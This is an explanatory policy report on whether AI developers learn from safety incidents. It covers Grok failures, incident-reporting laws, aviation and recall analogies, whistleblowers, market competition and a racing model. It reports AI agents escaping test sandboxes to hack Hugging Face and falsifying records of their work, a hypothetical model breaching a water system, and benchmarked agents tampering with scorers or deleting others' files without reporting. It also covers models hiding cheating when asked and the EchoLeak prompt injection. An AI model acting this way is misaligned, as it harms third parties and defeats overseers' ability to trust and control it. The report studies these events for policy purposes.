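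| May 2025 | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions | Someone had changed the instructions without authorization, bypassing the review process | xAI promised stricter review, a round-the-clock monitoring team and publication of the instructions |
| July 2025 | Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages | An update had brought outdated instructions into use, which led Grok to echo extremist posts | xAI removed the old code and rebuilt that part of the system |
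| January 2026 | Users had Grok turn photographs of women and children into sexualized images | X and Musk stressed the responsibility of users who asked for illegal images | X limited the feature to paying customers, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing |

The May incident is the clearest case of a company failing to learn. In both February and May, a single person was able to change what Grok told millions of people without anyone else's approval. Removing the bad instruction in February fixed Grok's behavior, but one person could still change its instructions without approval.

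The May remedy only partly covered the kind of failure that occurred in July. By xAI's account, an ordinary software update caused the July incident, and nobody bypassed the review this time. Stricter review would have helped only if it covered this kind of update and the reviewer had foreseen the effect. The monitoring team is harder to excuse, because xAI had set it up to catch bad answers that automated systems missed, yet the faulty update stayed in use for about 16 hours.

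Publishing the instructions let outsiders see that xAI had told Grok, two days before the worst posts, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that the company deleted this line afterwards. But xAI blamed a different set of instructions, so the published text was not enough to establish the cause.

Stricter control over Grok's written instructions would not have stopped users from editing photographs in the January incident, but xAI had received a different warning. In August 2025, a journalist found that its new video tool would produce topless clips of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. The clips harmed her image, but the finding led to no known change that would have prevented the January incident. Less than five months later, X made it easy for anyone to edit other people's photographs with Grok, and about two weeks passed before the first restriction.

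The January remedy also did not fully work. After X announced the block, Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of clothed people. Most of their attempts still produced sexualized images, even when they said the person had not consented.

The evidence leans toward xAI learning less from its failures than OpenAI does, but Grok's failures are also unusually visible. Grok posts many of its answers publicly, whereas ChatGPT's conversations are private unless a user shares them or a court obtains them. Nobody outside the companies knows how often each chatbot gives bad answers.

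### Changing a behavior and changing a release decision

The two cases show why outsiders can judge some kinds of response much better than others. Anyone with access to the product can fairly easily check whether a developer has fixed a particular behavior by repeating the request that caused the problem. Reuters needed only a few reporters and some photographs to show that X's remedy had failed.

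Changes in how a developer decides on releases are much harder to establish. Suppose OpenAI's testers had a bad feeling about a later model and the company held it back, as it promised in May 2025 to do. The public could not distinguish this from a technical delay. If the company had instead overruled the testers again and the model turned out well, the public would see only a successful release. GPT-5's better results could reflect a stricter release process or better training under the old one.

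The published flattery test is evidence that OpenAI now measures something it used to ignore, but it doesn't show whether a bad result would stop a launch. The training pauses after the 2026 breaches are more convincing on that point because the companies said what they had stopped and why.

Publicly verifiable changes have often followed external pressure. Allmendinger and colleagues mention that the self-driving car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and that Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. They attribute these changes to regulators, courts and the press rather than to the companies' own disclosures. But incidents that involve a court or regulator also leave public documents, so changes made without either may be missing from the record.

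It is easier to prove that a developer failed to learn from an incident than to prove that it learned. Two public incidents with the same cause were enough to show that xAI had not dealt with the weakness it discovered in February 2025. Showing that OpenAI's promise of May 2025 changed its decisions would require the company's internal records of a release on which testers' judgments conflicted with the quantitative results.

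## What incident reporting rules collect, and whether anyone learns from it

A government can find out some of what a developer knows about its own failures by requiring the developer to report them. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that do this for advanced AI. But nobody learns from a report unless it explains the failure, somebody competent reads it, and the lesson reaches the people who build AI systems. So far, most of the public argument has instead been about which events a developer has to report.

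### Triggers and deadlines

The EU has two sets of rules. Article 73 of its AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring staff or running a power grid, to report serious incidents, meaning events in which serious harm has already happened. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, allows them up to 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 if somebody has died, or 2 if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

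Article 55 separately requires companies that train the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission's 2025 code of practice for these models sets similar deadlines for these reports and adds a 5-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

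California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a definition of a "critical safety incident". They apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. An event counts if it falls into one of four categories:

1. Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
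3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | Has little to apply to until December 2027 |
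| EU code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office | In use, and the Commission can enforce the law behind it |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Department of Financial Services | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

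The first row needs explanation. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter III. Article 73 is in chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the one that determines which systems are high-risk, and until it applies, there is hardly anything to report.

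In March, New York's governor signed amendments that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, but New York's reporting deadline is still much shorter. According to law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the federal government may challenge both laws because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI rules they consider burdensome.

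### One near miss under each rule

Imagine a model in a developer's internal hacking test reaches the internet, guesses a password and logs in to a water company's control system. It sends a command to open a valve that would let untreated water into the supply. The command has no effect because engineers disconnected the valve for repairs the day before. The developer finds the login in its records a week later.

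| Rule | Would the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No. The event harmed nobody, and the model is not a high-risk system on the market |
| EU code of practice | Perhaps. The code lists cyberattacks, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests |
| California, SB 53 | Only if the model deceived its developer and the event shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
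| New York, RAISE Act | The same as in California, from January 2027 |

If the valve had been working and the water had made one person ill, the developer would probably have had to report the incident to California as a loss of control that caused injury, even though the model would have behaved the same way.

The deception category can include a near miss, but how close the event came to disaster doesn't matter. The developer might have to report the event only if the model had erased its login from the developer's records, although the danger to people drinking the water would be the same either way. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, whereas older hazardous industries collect them routinely.

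In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the Hugging Face breach under the states' definition. The breach had killed or injured nobody, which ruled out the first three categories. For the fourth, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or just used every means available to solve their task, and a materially higher risk of catastrophe seemed the hardest part to establish. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't answer such questions until somebody has investigated, and a report is supposed to start that investigation.

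On August 10, an official from California's emergency office told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He may have been right, but he spoke before the best evidence on deception was public. Later that month, the outside investigators at OpenAI reported that some agents had falsified records of their own work. That finding would still leave open the question of catastrophic risk. But a developer is supposed to weigh such evidence within 15 days, and establishing the falsification took more than a month.

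Even people who follow the law closely describe it differently. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for that hearing, lists death, injury and billion-dollar damage as reporting triggers but omits deception, the only category that could have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI ran. But the exclusion is for tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill.

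OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November, his office announced next steps toward mandatory standards.

### Where a report goes

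A report to a state can be very short. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists what New York requires: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. California requires the same information. New York's regulator can write further rules, which could require more detail, but California's emergency office has no such broad power.

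The emergency office must review the reports it receives. It houses the state's cybersecurity center, so it has some relevant staff. But *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, lists the sorting of incident information among the choices California still has to make.

Large developers also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. The state could learn of a breach like OpenAI's from these summaries even if the breach isn't a reportable incident. However, Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict officials from sharing such information, even with the federal agencies best able to use it.

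The public will learn much less. California exempts incident reports from public records requests. From 2027, its emergency office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymized, combined information, and New York's regulator must do the same from 2028. California's report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the text published by Counsel Stack.

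Anonymity is easy to protect when thousands of pilots file reports, but there are only about half a dozen frontier developers. If the yearly report explains a failure in enough detail for competitors to learn from it, they will probably be able to guess which developer it happened to. Without that detail, they will learn little more than that a failure occurred.

None of these authorities appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The first yearly report may give a number, but a zero could mean either that no incident met the threshold or that developers had not reported some that did.

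The EU's rules go further on paper. Under Article 73, a company that reports an incident must also investigate it, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the causes. The authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures, and must notify the Commission even if they do not act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the AI Office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and receives reports of serious incidents involving them. One central office is more likely than 27 national ones to notice the same fault in several products.

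But Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell other developers what went wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a separate agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, and unlike INPO in the nuclear industry, the forum doesn't inspect its members.

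### The records an investigator needs

In 2025, a flaw called EchoLeak let an attacker steal confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, by sending its user an email with hidden instructions. Public notices described what happened but not why the assistant followed the instructions. It may have failed to identify the hidden text as coming from an outsider, or identified it correctly and followed it anyway, and these two failures need different fixes.

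Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, use this case to show which records an investigator would need. They look for causes in how the developer built the system, the circumstances of the task, and the agent's own errors, such as overlooking a warning or misreading an instruction. To test these explanations, they want developers to report some information routinely and keep the more sensitive material for investigators.

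| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant logs, with private information removed | Complete inputs, outputs and written reasoning, with times |
| System | Exact version, published documentation and non-sensitive settings | Training details, a list of recent changes, and access to the same version |
| Tools | What each tool was and what it let the agent do | What the agent did with it, what came back, and any errors |

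The four items that the states require include almost none of this. The EU's code of practice comes closer because reports under it should include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. When the code was still a draft, Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis or what information to base it on.

Access to the version of the model involved in the incident may matter most. Anthropic corrected its first account of its breaches only after rerunning the models from the middle of the incidents. An investigator with only a written summary could not have rerun them. The model's written reasoning is also useful, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

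Records can also be deleted before anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers could arrange for it to store nothing. The April breach in Anthropic's own tests went unnoticed for about three months. If a similar failure happened at a customer's office, the logs could be gone before anyone noticed it, however strict the reporting deadline. Longer storage would help investigators but reduce privacy somewhat, so Ezell and colleagues suggest it mainly for risky uses, such as agents that make purchases or financial decisions.

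### Learning and punishment

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nine hazardous American industries, including pesticides and dams. It describes a reporting system by seven choices: its goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close to harm an event must come to count, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report.

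The goal affects most of the others. A system can help people learn from failures or hold companies responsible for them, but it rarely does both well, because people who expect punishment have a reason not to report. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government may need several systems, each with one goal.

Compulsory reporting can make people safer even if nobody learns from the reports. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies took more care when they knew they would have to report a breach. Some states had exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report thefts of it even when the thief had also taken the key. Where states closed that loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13%. The states' AI definition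 has several conditions, so it seems likely to produce similar loopholes.

A system that collects reports only of serious harm also misses most of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, and 82% caused none. If AI incidents are similar, developers could learn much more from events that the states don't require them to report. But a low threshold can give officials more reports than they have time to read.

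### How aviation collects mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood the controller's clearance, descended too early and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

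The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report anything that worries them, including their own mistakes. The FAA had NASA run it because NASA can't punish anyone in the airline business. NASA's analysts read the reports, sometimes call the reporter for details, and then remove identifying information. They send out warnings about urgent hazards and publish reports in a searchable database.

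A pilot who reports also gets some protection. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it records the violation but waives the fine or suspension. This applies only if the pilot sent the report within 10 days, didn't break the rule deliberately, and had no violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

| Design choice | California's SB 53 | Aviation's confidential system |
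|---|---|---|
| Goal | Evidence for policy, and accountability | Learning |
| Who reports | Developers, and the public if they wish | Individual aviation staff |
| Who receives it | A state emergency office | NASA, which does not regulate airlines |
| Threshold | Severe harm or certain deception | Any safety concern |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Reporter's identity | Known to the state | Removed by NASA |
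| Afterwards | Yearly summary for politicians | Warnings and a public database |

Wei and Heim call the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting. It has received more than 2 million reports and has revealed hazards that other sources missed. This shows that staff trust it and that it finds hazards, but not that it prevents crashes. Every American airline has had access to it since the 1970s, so there is no comparison group, and flying became safer for many other reasons. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how often a hazard occurs, because a pilot who expects to be caught has an extra reason to file one.

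In Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley's study, airlines did not improve after near misses that lacked an obvious danger, even with this system in place. Reporting can make these near misses visible, but airlines still have to decide that they matter.

The Federal Railroad Administration copied aviation's model, having NASA run the program and promising confidentiality, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined. Some later left because they thought it wasn't working. Those two features were evidently not enough, and Wei and Heim attribute part of aviation's success to involving the industry early in the design.

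AI developers probably wouldn't join a voluntary reporting program more readily than the railroads did. They compete over the technical details that a useful report would contain. Labor unions also help run some of aviation's voluntary programs, and AI companies have almost no unions. But airlines compete too, and aviation reports usually come from employees with licenses to protect. A similar system for AI would have to offer researchers protection they value as much.

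### What car recalls suggest about compulsory reporting

A carmaker can recall a defective model on its own initiative or because the government orders it to. Pamela Haunschild and Mooweon Rhee compared the two in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (2004), using data on companies that sold passenger cars in the United States from 1966 to 1999. Later government-ordered recalls fell more after voluntary recalls than after ordered ones. Haunschild and Rhee attribute this at least partly to shallower learning after an ordered recall, when a company tends to do what the regulator demands without asking how the defect arose.

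By their measure, a carmaker could appear to have learned without making better cars. Suppose two carmakers each produce ten defects a year. If one recalls cars voluntarily for eight of them and the other for only two, and the government orders recalls for the rest, the first will have fewer involuntary recalls although its cars are no better. Companies that volunteer may also have had better engineers all along. And some voluntary recalls happen because the company knows an order is coming, so the finding doesn't show that carmakers would have learned as much without a regulator.

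Compulsory reporting is also milder than an ordered recall, because the company has to describe the failure but can usually choose its own remedy. However, the company may investigate only enough to fill in the form. OpenAI and Anthropic published far more about their breaches in 2026 than any American law required. If companies came to treat a legally required four-item report as sufficient, the public could end up knowing less.

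Voluntary disclosure misses some incidents, though. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to an earlier incident, in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed it. A voluntary system would also attract the developers that least need pressure to report. The evidence from recalls and aviation favors combining compulsory and voluntary reporting over choosing one. Developers would have a legal duty to report serious events, including unauthorized access to other people's systems, and could report near misses through a confidential voluntary channel. Officials would judge a compulsory report by whether it was prompt and true, and ask for deeper analysis later.

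### Staff who report problems

Someone inside the company usually knows about a failure before any authority does. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both OpenAI's account and the researchers'.

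The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside organization that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

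Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company can have good reasons to control information about security flaws, and an employee can break a sensible rule with good intentions. But the effect on colleagues doesn't depend entirely on who is right, because a researcher who can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are allowed will probably have fewer of them.

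California's law protects staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. It does not protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR. It also covers only employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices an agent on the internet while doing other work may have no protection under this law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed the protection.

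Aviation's solution, in which NASA removes the reporter's name, would be harder to apply to AI developers. A pilot is one of hundreds of thousands, but if only five people worked on an AI test, their manager could still guess who filed the report.

### The European Commission's inquiries

By mid-October 2026, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

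The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could therefore demand the kind of evidence that the outside investigators at OpenAI had to negotiate for. Some lawyers argue, however, that the Act's research exemption covers these tests. If they are right, the EU has no authority over a model during the period when its developer may be running it with the fewest safeguards.

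The investigations could also affect what developers choose to disclose. Anthropic found its breaches by searching its own records, and it chose to publish them. A developer that had a similar breach and never looked for it would face no inquiry. If the Commission fines Anthropic, other developers will have a reason to search less thoroughly. The Commission could reduce that risk by lowering fines for companies that come forward early, much as the FAA waives penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes.

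## Whether an incident costs an AI developer its place in the market

An incident could cost an AI developer money through fines or lost customers. As with airlines and hospitals, competition can replace unsafe developers only if developers differ in safety, buyers can see the difference and switch, and carelessness costs a developer more than it saves. There is now good evidence that AI models differ in safety, but much weaker evidence that anyone leaves a developer over it.

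### How much developers differ

On December 1, 2026, the testing company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of AI models on 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

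These are some of the results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal's article:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
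| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. The four models with downloadable weights cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

Cheating rates differ between developers, but also between models from the same developer. Two Google models cheated at rates of 8.0% and 62.8%, so a buyer who knows only that a model comes from Google knows very little about how often it cheats. Part of that gap may come from size, since Flash is Google's cheaper line, and part from the newer generation being better. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Competition can favor safer developers only if the differences between them last. If a developer's worst model is off the market within a year, customers who left because of it may have left a company that was about to become safer.

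The ranking also changes with the hazard. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, as in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's assistant. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, gives success rates over 15 attacks of 2.3% and 2.5% against two of Google's Gemini 4 models, the lowest of all. The rates were 64.7% against Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against a model from Nvidia. A company whose agents read strangers' email could sensibly prefer Google, while a company worried about cheating would prefer OpenAI.

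Small differences near the top mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, almost reaching Gemini 4 Neon's score. Harder tests can also reveal cheating in models that appear not to cheat on other tests. In July, the UK AI Security Institute gave five frontier models hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

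### What buyers can see for themselves

Faisal calls the tracker the first independent yardstick for this question. If that is right, buyers have had one for less than a week, so it can't have influenced anybody's choice after the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

Buyers can also test models themselves, which airline passengers can't do with airlines. Suppose a company gives a model five tasks like Gray Swan's and checks the work carefully. A model that cheats half the time, like Grok 4.7, would almost certainly give itself away:

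$$1 - (1-0.509)^5 \approx 0.97$$

Detecting smaller differences takes much more checking. A buyer would need to check nearly 600 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between cheating rates of 4.1% and 8.0%. The buyer would also have to check carefully, because an agent that has fooled a scorer produces work that looks finished.

None of this testing would have warned customers of the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic, which happened during tests without the usual safeguards and in some cases involved unreleased models. A customer could have been satisfied with ChatGPT while OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

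### Whether customers left

According to the available figures, ChatGPT kept growing after the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. It had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI reported about 700 million that August and 800 million in October. Some people may have left because of the update, and growth might have been faster without it, but any loss was too small to show in the total. The faulty version was in use for only a few days, and many of its users liked it.

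The breach at Hugging Face was a more serious failure. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, 2026. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11 the company had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of its new Astra model was straining its computing capacity.

That is a sign of strong demand rather than a before-and-after comparison. But losing customers may not hurt a frontier developer much at present, because a company with more customers than it can serve can replace those who leave over safety. Siddiqui mentions resignations among the events before OpenAI's turn toward caution, so staff may have put more pressure on the company than subscribers did.

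xAI's record is similar. On July 14, 2025, less than a week after Grok had praised Hitler, the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got contracts of the same size.) In January 2026, while users were still making sexualized images with Grok, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors. Both deals had been under negotiation before the incidents, so they don't show that the buyers and investors were indifferent. They do show that neither incident was bad enough to stop a deal.

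Governments reacted more strongly than customers did. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the images. Both lifted their blocks within weeks, after X promised safeguards.

### What buyers choose on

Business customers seem to switch AI suppliers less often than the frequent release of new models would suggest. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 people who make technical decisions at companies for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Over the previous year, 11% had switched suppliers, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. Even so, Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in late 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, and that Anthropic took the lead with 32%. Menlo attributes such shifts mainly to performance, especially at writing code. The firm has invested in Anthropic, so its estimates deserve some caution, but it would also have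 had good reason to mention safety if customers had.

Price also affects a developer's place in the market. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the use of Chinese models with downloadable weights by American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the companies choose these models because they work well and are cheap and easy to customize. The chairs consider their use a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work.

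If Kimi's result on prompt injection is typical of Chinese models, these buyers are accepting more risk of hijacking in exchange for a lower price, and competition would be favoring less safe models. However, the chairs have a political interest in the subject, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can add its own safeguards.

### Why developers have left the market

Three well-funded AI developers effectively gave up the race in 2024, when larger companies hired their leaders and licensed their technology.

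| Developer | Who hired its leaders | What the developer did next |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection (March) | Microsoft | Turned from its consumer chatbot, Pi, to selling AI to businesses |
| Adept (June) | Amazon | Gave up training its own general models to work on agents |
| Character.AI (August) | Google | Kept its chatbots, but relied more on other companies' models |

The three companies gave commercial reasons, and none mentioned safety. Training a frontier model had become extremely expensive, and Adept said that continuing would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money.

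In October 2024, two months after the deal with Google, a mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. More families sued. The company stayed open, and in November 2025 it stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. It made this change under legal pressure, without a competitor having to replace it.

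Since then, xAI has become part of SpaceX, but it still develops Grok. No frontier developer appears to have left the market over safety. With so few companies, this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that each of six developers had a 5% chance per year of closing because of an incident, which would be a harsh market. The chance that none of them closed in three years would still be about 40%:

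$$0.95^{6\times 3} \approx 0.40$$

The closest example of an exit over safety is Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting its vehicles' safety. Cruise never resumed driverless rides for the public. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the service, citing the cost and growing competition. The stated reasons were again commercial, but the accident had kept Cruise's driverless taxis out of service while its competitor Waymo expanded. Cruise's withdrawal began with a regulator's decision, and the victim was a bystander, who could not have punished Cruise by taking another taxi.

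### When a developer replaces its own model

Replacement can also happen inside a company. Suppose, for illustration, that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon each handle half the tasks people give to Google's agents. At Gray Swan's rates, the agents would cheat in 35.4% of runs. If Google then withdrew Flash and everyone moved to Neon, the rate would fall to 8.0%, although neither model had changed.

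Like the retail chain's replacement of a bad store, this improvement would count as selection in data on models and as a within-firm effect in data on companies. Whether Google had learned anything would depend on why Neon cheats less. Google would have learned something if its engineers had studied Flash's cheating and changed how they train models. If Neon cheats less only because it is larger and finds honest solutions more easily, the next cheap model could be as bad as Flash.

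Developers can withdraw a model much faster than a market can replace it. OpenAI stopped all work with the main model behind the Hugging Face breach within days of discovering what it had done. But customers can resist, as they did when OpenAI first tried to replace GPT-4o. Nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. The House report warns that removing Chinese models from American companies later would take years.

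### When staff leave to start a rival

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and several colleagues left OpenAI after disagreeing with its leaders about the company's direction, including its approach to safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said that the company would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

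*Pre-entry experience and the heterogeneity in startup performance* (Bahoo-Torodi, Fontana and Malerba, 2026) covers all the startups that entered the US AI industry between 1980 and 2014. Those founded by former employees of AI companies survived longer than those whose founders had no experience related to AI, and more of them went public or were sold. Startups whose founders came from universities, suppliers or customers did about as well as those founded by former employees of AI companies, though former employees of suppliers accounted for this group's better survival.

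The study covers a period before today's frontier developers existed, apart from Google's early work, and it measures survival rather than safety. But it supports the idea that founders bring useful knowledge from their old employers. If some of that knowledge concerns what went wrong there, the new company has learned from another firm's failures before it opens. In the economists' formula, this learning would appear as net entry.

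The departure can also make the old company worse, because the people who leave over safety are probably those who cared most about it. Suppose a single developer has 5 incidents per million tasks. Its most careful staff leave and start a rival with a rate of 2, and without them the old company's rate rises to 6. If the new company wins 20% of the market, the industry's average is

$$0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 2 = 5.2$$

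which is worse than before. In this example, the industry becomes safer only if the new company gets more than a quarter of the market. Anthropic has grown well beyond a marginal position, but nobody can say how careful OpenAI would have been if its founders had stayed.

A new company also adds another competitor, which may push all of them to hurry.

### A race that the careful can lose

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Team $i$ has a capability $c_i$, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and it chooses a level of safety $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest

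$$c_i - s_i$$

wins. The winner's AI then avoids disaster with probability $s_i$. A team that takes no precautions causes a disaster for certain if it wins.

Take the most hostile version, in which a team considers a competitor's success no better than a disaster, and suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader has to stay ahead of a runner-up that would give up every precaution to win. It can therefore afford exactly as much safety as it has lead:

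$$s = \min(1,\; c_1 - c_2)$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the capabilities of the best and second-best teams. If more teams take part, the best two are likely to be closer together. With two teams, the average lead is a third of $\mu$, and with five it is a sixth. Working through the model gives these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
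|---|---|---|
| $\mu = 1$, two teams | 67% | 67% |
| $\mu = 1$, five teams | 83% | 83% |
| $\mu = 4$, two teams | 8% | 23% |
| $\mu = 4$, five teams | 33% | 45% |

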